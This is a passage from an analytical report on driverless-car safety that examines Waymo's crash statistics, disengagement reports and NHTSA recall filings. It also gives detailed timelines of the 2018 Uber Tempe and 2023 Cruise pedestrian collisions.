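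Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a failure to show that its failure rate is no higher than a benchmark. If the benchmark is a probability F of failure per mile, the probability that a fleet with exactly that failure rate drives n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. Researchers can be 95% confident that the fleet's true rate is no higher than F once it has driven far enough without a failure for this probability to fall to 5%. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. With that rate as the benchmark, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death.

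The same formula works for encounters with a hazard. Suppose a fleet comes to a flooded road once every 20 million miles, or about 14 times in 271.3 million miles. Suppose also that the cars make the wrong choice every time, and that one wrong choice in ten causes a serious injury. There would then be a 23% chance that none of the 14 encounters led to a serious injury. If there were one or two such crashes, the overall reduction would still be above 90%. If all 14 encounters passed without harm, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of harm per encounter is below 19%.

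The cars also run the same software, so they can all fail at once. Zipper reports that when a power cut put out the traffic lights in much of San Francisco on December 20, 2025, many Waymo cars froze and blocked major intersections. Thousands of human drivers rarely make the same mistake on the same evening. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of automated cars' crashes and disengagements happen in situations that are routine for a person. If that is roughly right, what human drivers find difficult is a poor guide to where the cars will fail.

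Deaths are the rare outcome that matters most. Waymo's total mileage has nearly reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but those miles have to be free of deaths. By January 2026, after around 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, a seven-car crash in San Francisco and another crash in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zipper, Waymo was not directly responsible for either. A 2026 California State Assembly document also puts the number of deaths reported to NHTSA since 2021 at two for all driverless-car companies combined.

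Waymo's three crashes involving serious injury or death through June 2026 probably include both fatal crashes. If so, its surface-street record contains at most one other fatal crash, not counting any among the cases with no police report. With two deaths instead of none, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 578 million miles.

Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, divided Waymo's 127 million miles by two deaths and got one death per 63.5 million miles, which is worse than the American average of one per 80 million. Two deaths are too few to show much. At the average rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 1.6, and a count of two is compatible with anything from one death per 18 million miles to one per 525 million. The comparison also counts deaths inconsistently, a flaw Waymo avoids by counting vehicles. The national rate counts a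 death in a seven-car crash once, while each of the seven drivers' separate records would include it.

Raifman himself agrees that there are too few miles for a clear conclusion. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also agrees and thinks it would take about 2 billion miles. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, says there are too few miles to draw a conclusion about fatal crashes alone. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate to within 20%, and that about 96 people would die over that distance.

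In the meantime, Waymo points to simulations. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is consistent with the low rate of serious injuries. But because people caused all of these crashes, the simulations don't show how often the software would cause crashes that a human driver wouldn't.

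### What test drivers' takeovers show

Until this year, California had a second source of evidence that was, in principle, much more relevant to judgment. The California Code of Regulations' section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required every company testing on public roads to report each time the automated mode ended because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take over for safety. The company had to explain in non-technical language who started the disengagement, where it happened and what caused it.

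The state did not provide a list of causes, so companies described them in their own words. In 2017, according to The Robot Report, Waymo attributed 19 of its 63 disengagements to an "unwanted maneuver", 16 to a "perception discrepancy", 5 to a wrong prediction of what other road users would do, and most of the rest to hardware or software.

Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, sorted the reports from 2022 and 2023 into categories of their own:

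| Category | Share of disengagements |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 24% |
| Planning | 21% |
| Perception | 17% |
| System, such as hardware faults | 17% |
| Control | 11% |
| Localisation (the car's estimate of its own position) | 9% |
| Causes outside the automated driving system | 1% |

Prediction and planning together make up 45%, far more than perception. This is consistent with Popov and colleagues' model, in which decisions account for most of the risk once perception is excellent, but the data are too poor to support much. Only 4% of the reports had a distinct description, and the rest repeated stock phrases. Khan and colleagues also warn that their categories describe what the car did badly, usually not the root cause. If a car misjudges where a cyclist is heading because it measured the cyclist's speed wrongly, the report may well list the failure under prediction. Test drivers also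 started 86% of the disengagements, sometimes only as a precaution.

Journalists and campaigners have mostly ignored the causes of disengagements and simply calculated miles per disengagement. In the last full reporting year, from December 2024 to November 2025, companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* lists 646 miles per disengagement for Nuro, 19,234 for Waymo and 60,682 for Zoox, and uses these figures to argue that Nuro's cars are not ready. Zoox's figure is about three times Waymo's, even though NHTSA determined that Zoox's cars contributed to four collisions by braking hard. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) had warned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

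The ratio is misleading partly because companies differ in what they report. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* describes how Apple at first included ordinary software warnings, switched halfway through the year to significant events only, and then had much better numbers. An earlier study that Khan and colleagues summarise found that two companies accounted for about 147,000 of the nearly 160,000 disengagements between 2014 and 2018. Testing on easy roads also improves a company's ratio. The ratio excludes rides under a deployment permit, where Waymo's most mature driving takes place.

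A company could also improve its disengagement rate by telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, estimated that 13 of 69 disengagements started by its drivers would have ended in a crash if the driver had done nothing, Automotive Fleet reported. A count of crashes narrowly avoided would provide a good deal of evidence about judgment, but the state never required companies to report one.

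New rules took effect on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) no longer lists disengagement reports among companies' duties. Companies must now report these instead, depending on the type of permit:

- collisions and miles driven
- hard braking during tests
- cars that have become immobilised while operating without a driver
- failures of the system that affect its driving
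- notices from police officers who have seen a car break a traffic law

Hard braking, getting stuck and breaking the law are things the car does, so these reports should be better evidence about its decisions than takeovers that depended on a test driver's nerves. But a takeover apparently no longer needs its own report if the driver stepped in because the car chose a bad path and nothing in the system malfunctioned. Readers also can't tell from the new categories whether a car braked hard because it saw a pedestrian late or because it mistook a shadow for one.

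Collision reports have the same limitation. Li and colleagues tried to trace the causes of 15 intersection crashes step by step. They succeeded for the human drivers, finding that nine had run a stop sign or a red light and that parked cars had blocked somebody's view in about half of the crashes. They could not do the same for the automated cars. Although these cars record extensive data, their software is a black box and the reports do not include what it perceived or decided.

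### Koopman's objections to net statistics

Koopman accepts that driverless cars should cause no more harm on average than human drivers, and once they meet that standard, he doesn't want to hold them back to get a better average. But he doesn't think the average alone settles whether they are safe enough. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that driverless cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but that all 10,000 victims are children hit on marked school crossings by speeding cars that ran red lights. He thinks the public would rightly reject this outcome, despite the 30,000 fewer deaths a year.

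He calls a concentration of harm like this a risk hot spot. He stresses that he doesn't expect this particular one, but he gives real examples of behaviour that could produce others, including driving into flood water, entering closed construction areas and passing stopped school buses.

Waymo's figures are good evidence against part of this. Injury crashes with pedestrians are down by 93% and those with cyclists by 86%, so the cars have not made their passengers safer at the expense of people outside. But Koopman's examples are situations, and a problem with school buses will not appear in a table sorted by type of crash until a child gets hurt, even though a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone has already given evidence of how it makes decisions. Waiting for injuries is a slow way to find out about a bad decision that comes up 14 times, as the calculation for flooded roads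 shows.

Supporters of rapid expansion make a moral argument. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares Waymo's results with a drug trial that is stopped early because it would be unethical to keep giving anyone the placebo. Waymo similarly cites a RAND study in which putting slightly better cars on the road early prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. These are strong arguments for letting the cars drive, but they are weaker as a reply to Koopman, because doctors withhold even a drug with a large net benefit from patients known to react badly to it. An operator can likewise keep its cars off flooded roads while still running them elsewhere.

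Some of the other objections concern whether the average itself is right:

- **Empty cars.** About half of Waymo's miles in California are without passengers, so there are fewer people on board to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not somebody is in the car. Since crashes with airbags are down by 82%, just like those with injuries, empty seats cannot explain much of the reduction.
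- **New cars.** A new robotaxi has safety features that a 20-year-old car lacks. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than those in recent models, so the age of the cars makes little difference either.
- **More driving.** If robotaxis are cheap and pleasant, people may travel more, and deaths per person could rise even as deaths per mile fall. Waymo answers that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel out the benefit. This undersells its case. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

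Remote staff are harder to account for. They respond when Waymo's cars request guidance in unusual situations, so the record reflects the performance of both the cars and the staff, and nobody outside Waymo knows how often a person supplied the judgment.

Software updates are the most serious difficulty with relying on past crash rates. Koopman told Zipper that a bad update could make a good car dangerous overnight, and that companies should restart their mile counts from zero after every major change. Waymo replies that it tests each version before release, that studies of other safety technologies also pool different versions, and that most of its miles are recent. The last point is true, since more than half of its 271.3 million miles came after the 127 million that Zipper reported.

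A reset would also be less of a setback than it seems. A new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show, by Kalra and Paddock's formula, that it has such crashes no more often than human drivers do. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week can cover that distance within weeks. The new version would again need 275 million miles without a death to show the same for fatal crashes.

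Koopman also objects when companies dismiss crashes that were another driver's fault. This doesn't affect Waymo's comparison, which counts crashes regardless of fault, but he suggests a better test. If another driver runs a red light and hits the robotaxi, he would ask whether the robotaxi detected the other car, whether it had time to stop, and whether it stopped. These questions separate perception from judgment in a single crash, and answering them requires the car's logs.

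## Safety recalls in which driverless cars detected a hazard and acted wrongly

Outsiders rarely see those logs. But when Waymo decides that its cars have a safety defect, it has to file a recall report with NHTSA, in which it describes what went wrong. Eight recalls between February 2024 and November 2026 concern how the cars reacted to something on the road. "Recall" is slightly misleading, because Waymo owns all the cars and usually fixes them with a software update, often before it files the report.

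The standard form has a field for the cause of the defect. In the first six reports, Waymo left it blank or entered "NR", for "not reported". The causes given here therefore come from what Waymo wrote in other fields, and whether a mistake is classed as one of perception, prediction or judgment sometimes depends on a word or two.

### A towed truck, a utility pole and a series of gates

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up from behind in that lane hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars were moving only a little faster than the pickup, and no one was injured. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, Waymo attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of where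 the pickup would go, and says it had updated the whole fleet by January 12, 2024.

The pickup was not travelling in the direction it faced, so its heading, normally a good guide to a vehicle's path, was misleading. The next car to arrive had the same software and made the same mistake. Nothing in the report suggests that the cars failed to detect the pickup.

The second recall followed a collision on May 21, 2024, when an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, Waymo lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

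- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map showed no hard road edge in front of it
- the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score"
- the pole was in the car's intended path
- there was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how bad it would be to hit the object. If so, the car detected the pole but treated it as safe to hit, like a plastic bag or a small branch. Such an estimate is close to C2 in the threshold formula, the harm from a missed hazard. Waymo places the score in the perception system, but under the definitions used here it belongs at least partly to judgment, because it concerns how much harm a collision would do. The map should have been a backup but lacked the necessary line. Waymo corrected both the software and the map by June 6, 2024.

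The third recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers 1,212 vehicles and concerns collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked Waymo about seven that occurred between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo attributes the collisions either to how the software detected the barrier or to how it responded, but doesn't say how many were of each kind. Thin chains may be harder to detect than solid gates, but this is a guess. Waymo says a software release that reached the whole fleet by December 26, 2024 made such collisions much less likely.

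### School buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with nobody behind the wheel approached a school bus in Atlanta from a side street while children were getting off. The bus had its red lights flashing and had extended its stop arm and the crossing arm that keeps children from walking too close to its front bumper. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation, the car stopped, then steered right to clear the front corner of the bus and left across its front, passing the crossing arm near the children. It drove away along the other side of the bus, past the stop arm.

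The car had evidently detected the bus, since it stopped for it and then steered around it. Waymo explained why its cars did such things in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Pieced together, the explanation goes like this:

1. The software already contained a courtesy rule, under which a car should avoid holding up priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses.
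2. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which Waymo rolled out broadly in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do.
3. Under the new method, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes determined that it might be in the way of the bus, or of another priority vehicle.
4. The courtesy rule then applied, and the car moved off to get out of the way while the bus was still showing its stop signals.

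The courtesy rule is sensible in other situations, such as when a city bus is trying to pull out. Waymo says the rule did not lead to this behaviour before the August release. The prediction engineers may have improved their part of the software by every measure they used and still made the cars worse at deciding what to do around school buses.

The deeper fault was that the software ranked not impeding others above the legal duty to stay stopped for a school bus. One could also call this a prediction failure, because the change in prediction triggered the decision to move, but a correct prediction would not have justified that decision. Even if the car had been in the bus's way, the law required it to stay put until the bus withdrew its signals. Waymo says its updated software no longer puts not impeding others ahead of remaining stationary for a school bus.

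The case also supports Koopman's warning that an update can make a good car dangerous overnight. Waymo dates the first known event to September 22, within days of the broad rollout. By then its cars had driven more than 100 million miles, almost all of them with software that did not have the problem.

#### The remark about the sensors

In the safety risk field of its recall report, Waymo accepts that driving past a stopped school bus may raise the risk of a collision compared with waiting. It adds that no collisions occurred and that the sensor suite "remained fully functional while driving past a stopped school bus". Waymo is inferring safety from perception here, even though the car had just made a bad decision.

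Waymo's remark has some merit. A driver who passes a school bus while looking at a phone is much more dangerous than a car that is watching in every direction and ready to brake. If a child had stepped out some distance ahead, the Waymo car would probably have stopped, and its low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians is good evidence for this. Waymo also describes the sensors as designed to "detect and avoid" people, which covers responding as well as seeing. It offers this as a reason the risk was smaller, which is a more modest claim than that the cars were safe.

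The rule about school buses exists for cases where a driver sees the child too late. No sensor on the car can see through a bus. At 20 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs almost 6 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If a child ran out from behind the bus 3 metres in front of the car, the car would hit them. A car that waits doesn't need to spot the child. Stopping and then moving off may even be worse than never stopping, because a child who sees the car stop may think it is safe to cross.

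#### After the update

Waymo sent the corrected software to its cars between November 5 and November 17, 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all dated between September 25 and November 14, and of no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed the changes had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, and that it declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. Austin's school district told NHTSA that five more incidents occurred in November, after Waymo said it had made updates.

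The incidents continued. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that was picking up pupils. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, but it drove on after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the signals were not active. This sounds very different from the fault in the recall report. The car's software seems to have had trouble identifying what it detected, and a new ranking of courtesy and waiting could not have helped with that.

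On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished the update. The incidents did not necessarily become more frequent, because the faulty release was in broad use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, whereas NHTSA's first investigation stayed open for almost a year afterwards. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

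According to the same article, the school districts counted 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Even if none of the 25 led to a collision, the method used earlier for flooded roads would give 95% confidence only that the chance of a collision per violation was below about 11%, which is little reassurance when children are getting off a bus.

### Flooded roads

The flood recall of May 2026 is the clearest case of a bad decision. It covers 3,791 vehicles and was triggered by an empty robotaxi that detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit on April 20 and kept driving. According to the NHTSA filing, the defect is limited to higher-speed roads and could cause a loss of control. The filing mentions no collision or injury.

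Waymo calls the water "potentially untraversable", so the software had apparently not established whether the car could get through. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, and slowing down while carrying on would have been a reasonable compromise for a large puddle. The software may have required too high a probability of deep water before stopping, or given too little weight to the consequences of driving into it. Better depth measurement would have made the choice easier, but the car already had enough information to treat the water as a hazard, and a cautious driver would not enter water of unknown depth.

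Waymo's first remedy left that decision unchanged. Beginning on the day of the incident, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. Its staff would determine in advance where the cars' judgment could not be trusted until a final remedy was ready. Waymo was still working on that remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended version describing one.

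### Freeways and hand signals

Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones three times in 2026. On April 11, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on April 19 five more did. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars noticed and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car had started "freaking out" as it approached a place where lanes merged.

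Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on June 8. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo writes that the cars entered construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, because they did not recognise the zone, or both. For the Phoenix events, Waymo mentions only a failure to recognise the closure signs, which is a failure of perception. For the Bay Area events, it gives both explanations without saying which applied.

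The June remedy addressed both. The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them higher relative to other hazards and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo improved how it keeps cars out of planned closures and had remote staff give more help to cars that entered one anyway. It began resuming freeway trips on June 25, and all its driverless cars had the new software by June 29.

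The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) quotes recall documents that list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. They list three more on November 9, when three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another Waymo car came up behind a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. The Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to get past, and police blocked it.

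On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes a spokesperson who called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. He said the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the events of May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. About a week after the ban took effect, Waymo also halted freeway trips in the rest of the country.

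The regulator acted before anyone was injured. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways and counts only crashes, so it would have included none of these events, and its low crash rates could not have revealed the problem.

Mack Hogan, a car journalist, described the traffic break in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*. He wrote that he had no idea what a traffic break was when he first met one, but hung back because a police car was swerving in front of him. He didn't need a rule from the driver's handbook to do that. He also doubts that the incident would have ended very badly, since Waymo's cars are good at not hitting things. This is the same defence as the remark about the sensors, but it is weaker here because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. With the braking assumed for the school bus, a car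 at 65 mph needs about 60 metres to stop. People working on a road they believe is closed are also less likely to be watching for traffic.

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, and each appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns the closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and is still developing a remedy, so for now the cars stay off freeways. The other concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), that recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on November 6.

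A blocked view limits what human drivers can perceive, as well as what driverless cars can. A person whom a police officer has told to wait, and who then loses sight of the officer behind a lorry, will usually assume that the instruction still holds. A car also needs judgment to decide what to do when a signal disappears, even though the problem begins with a blocked view.

### What the stated causes add up to

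The table assigns each cause strictly by Waymo's published wording, or by press reports for the two recalls of November 2026.

| Recall | Vehicles | Deciding words | Assigned to | Reported harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed truck, 24E-013 | 444 | "incorrectly predicted the future motion" | Prediction | 2 collisions, no injuries | Software update |
| Utility pole, 24E-049 | 672 | "assigned a low damage score"; map "did not include a hard road edge" | Mixture of perception, judgment and a map error | 1 collision, no injuries | Software and map updates |
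| Gates and chains, 25E-034 | 1,212 | "detected or how the Waymo ADS responded" | Perception or judgment | 16 collisions, no injuries | Software update |
| School buses, 25E084 | 3,067 | "changes to the method for predicting"; "reasoned that it should proceed" | Mixture of prediction and judgment | 12 citations, no collisions | Software update |
| Flooded roads, 26E026 | 3,791 | "may slow but not stop in response to detecting" | Judgment | None reported | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
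| Freeway construction zones, 26E035 | 3,871 | "inappropriately prioritizing"; "and/or failing to recognize" | Mixture of perception and judgment | None reported | Software update and operational changes |
| Closed freeway lanes, reported by Claims Journal | 4,488 | "may enter and continue driving" | Unclear, as the words describe only the behaviour | 11 incidents, no collisions | In development; no freeway trips |
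| Police hand signals, reported by Claims Journal | 4,488 | "the officer was then temporarily obstructed" | Mixture of perception and judgment | 1 collision | Software update |

Only the flood recall involved a failure of judgment alone. In the school bus recall, the cars also detected the hazard, but they made a faulty prediction and then acted wrongly. These two recalls show that premise 3 can fail repeatedly in a car with excellent sensors, but not that it usually fails. However, Waymo does not attribute any of the eight recalls to perception alone, although the Phoenix freeway events, taken by themselves, would be a failure of perception alone.

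If bad judgment were the main danger, one might expect a different pattern of collisions. Of the 20 collisions in the table, 17 were with gates, chains or the pole, and may have involved a failure of detection or classification. The school bus, flood and freeway recalls involve no reported collisions, but they are alarming because a single collision could do so much harm. A car that drives into a road crew at freeway speed could kill several people, whereas one that clips a gate at low speed damages some paint.

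Waymo itself supplied all of these explanations, and nobody outside the company can check whether the software really "reasoned" as the school bus report describes. A manufacturer may also prefer to blame a fault that sounds easy to fix, and a misplaced priority sounds easier to fix than a camera that can't make out cones at night. However, Waymo volunteered unflattering details in the school bus report, including that its own update had triggered the behaviour.

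The recalls also don't show whether Waymo's cars make such mistakes more often than people do. Nobody seems to have counted how often human drivers hit badly towed pickups or drive between the cones into a closed lane. Some figures exist for school buses. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass them illegally before it decided on the recall, but the report does not include those rates. Human drivers do make this mistake. When the Waymo car passed the bus in Austin on January 12, five other vehicles passed it too.

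### Repairing priorities one at a time

Waymo addressed the school bus and freeway problems in the same way, by reversing two considerations that the software had ranked in the wrong order. Waiting for a school bus now outranks courtesy, and construction zones rank higher relative to other freeway hazards. Both problems then returned in some form. There is no sign of a second recall for towed trucks or utility poles, but that is weak evidence that narrower faults are easier to repair. They may simply come up less often, because Waymo describes the combination of tow truck and pickup as exceptionally rare, while its cars meet school buses every school day.

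Engineers who rank 20 considerations in a fixed order have 190 pairs to get right, and they will usually learn that a pair is in the wrong order only when a situation brings the two into conflict. Even an order that is usually right can be wrong in particular cases. Normally a car should keep out of a coned-off lane, but if a lorry is drifting into its path and the closed lane is empty, it should probably go between the cones. To get both cases right, the software has to estimate how likely and how bad each kind of harm would be in that situation.

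The recurrences in October and November do not prove that the new priorities failed, because Waymo has not published their cause and the cars may not have recognised the closures. Waymo lists 13 cars entering construction zones between April 11 and May 18, and 11 incidents between October 1 and November 9, a period of about the same length. These counts don't show whether the June remedy helped, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and does not say how many freeway miles its cars drove in either period.

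Hogan is optimistic about fixing such problems as they come up, which is also how people learn to drive. The great advantage over human learning is that a correction reaches thousands of cars within weeks. But a correction may stop working when other parts of the software change. The courtesy rule caused no known trouble at school buses until a change elsewhere in the software gave it new inputs. The same could happen to any rule Waymo adds today, so its engineers would have to repeat every old test after each update.

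One part of the June remedy, slowing down when the car detects that it *may* be in a construction zone, depends less on having foreseen the right conflict. It gives the car time to find out more and makes a collision less severe if the car is wrong. The flooded car also slowed down, but slowing down was not enough for that hazard.

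## Three pedestrian collisions, step by step

Waymo's recall reports explain each defect in a few sentences. Two earlier collisions, involving cars run by Uber and Cruise, are much better documented because investigators obtained the cars' logs and published timelines in steps of a second or less. Each car had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before hitting her. Less is public about a third collision, in which a Waymo car struck a child in January 2026, but it raises the question of whether a car that reacts faster than a person can still be going too fast.

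### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system was approaching at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

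| Seconds before impact | Sensed by | Software's conclusion | Car's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Lidar | An unknown object, standing still | Continues |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Lidar | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, either standing still or travelling along the next lane | Continues |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Lidar | A bicycle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | Continues |
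| 1.5 | Lidar | An unknown object, standing still, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Lidar | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Lidar | Still on course for a collision | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0 | | | Hits her at 39 mph |

She died. The system had reported no sensor failures during the trip, and Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

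The path of a person walking steadily across a road is easy to extrapolate. The software failed to do so because it discarded the object's earlier positions each time the classification changed, then relied on default predictions for the new class. It treated an unknown object as stationary and usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. Neither prediction fits someone crossing from the side. If the software had consistently classified someone as a pedestrian, it could in principle use their velocity to predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk. But it never classified the woman as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not consider jaywalkers.

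Classification is part of perception as defined here, so the Tempe crash involved a failure of perception as well as judgment. But the car could have slowed down without classifying the pedestrian correctly. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and could have stopped in that distance by braking at 2.7 metres per second squared, well under half of the 7 that Uber allowed. A classification that keeps changing is a sign that something is wrong, and a cautious driver who couldn't make out what was on the road ahead would have slowed down.

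Uber had also designed the software to hold back braking for the first second of an emergency, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path or the operator took over. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After that second, the software braked hard only if it could prevent the collision completely within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

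When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had taken full effect instantly. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could increase, so even without the one-second delay, the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph.

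Uber relied on the operator to respond to emergencies, but the car did not alert her when one began. Six seconds before impact, she looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, and kept looking there for five seconds. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving that evening looking down. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing causes. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The later discussion of human supervisors covers how far anyone can rely on a person to stay attentive in that job.

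The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated what that system would have done under 20 variations of the woman's movement. It would have recognised her as a hazard only at 50 metres, about three seconds after Uber's radar first detected her, and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Yet the car would have missed her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simpler system would therefore have done better with much less warning, although the simulation may be too favourable, because Volvo ran it and assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

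Uber later changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could not prevent a collision. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal.

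Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events that followed and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find their technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in their reports. Times in this table count from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

| Seconds | Sensed | Software's conclusion | Car's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman walks through the car's lane | She will be out of the way in time | Speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
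| −4.8 | The woman and the Nissan in the next lane | Predicts paths that could collide, but does not consider a collision | Keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | A camera captures the Nissan hitting her | None | Continues at about 18 mph |
| −2.0 | Tracking of the woman becomes intermittent | None | Continues |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | None yet | Speeds up slightly |
| −0.41 to −0.25 | Something occupies the space ahead | A collision is imminent | Sends braking and steering commands at 19.1 mph |
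| 0 | Her body touches the front bumper | A side impact | Hits her at 18.6 mph, brakes hard and runs over her |
| 1.78 | | | Stops |
| 1.83 | A side camera shows her legs | Does not classify or track them | Starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | A wheel has been slipping | The car's movement is impaired | Slows gradually |
| 8.8 | | | Stops after about 20 feet |

She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

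The car's first prediction, that the woman would leave its lane before it got there, was correct. Based on that prediction, it sped up towards a person in a crosswalk, which Koopman considers a possible violation of California law, and so it was going faster when something unexpected happened. Unlike Uber's software, which had failed to predict where a pedestrian would go, Cruise's software predicted this correctly but left little margin for anything else.

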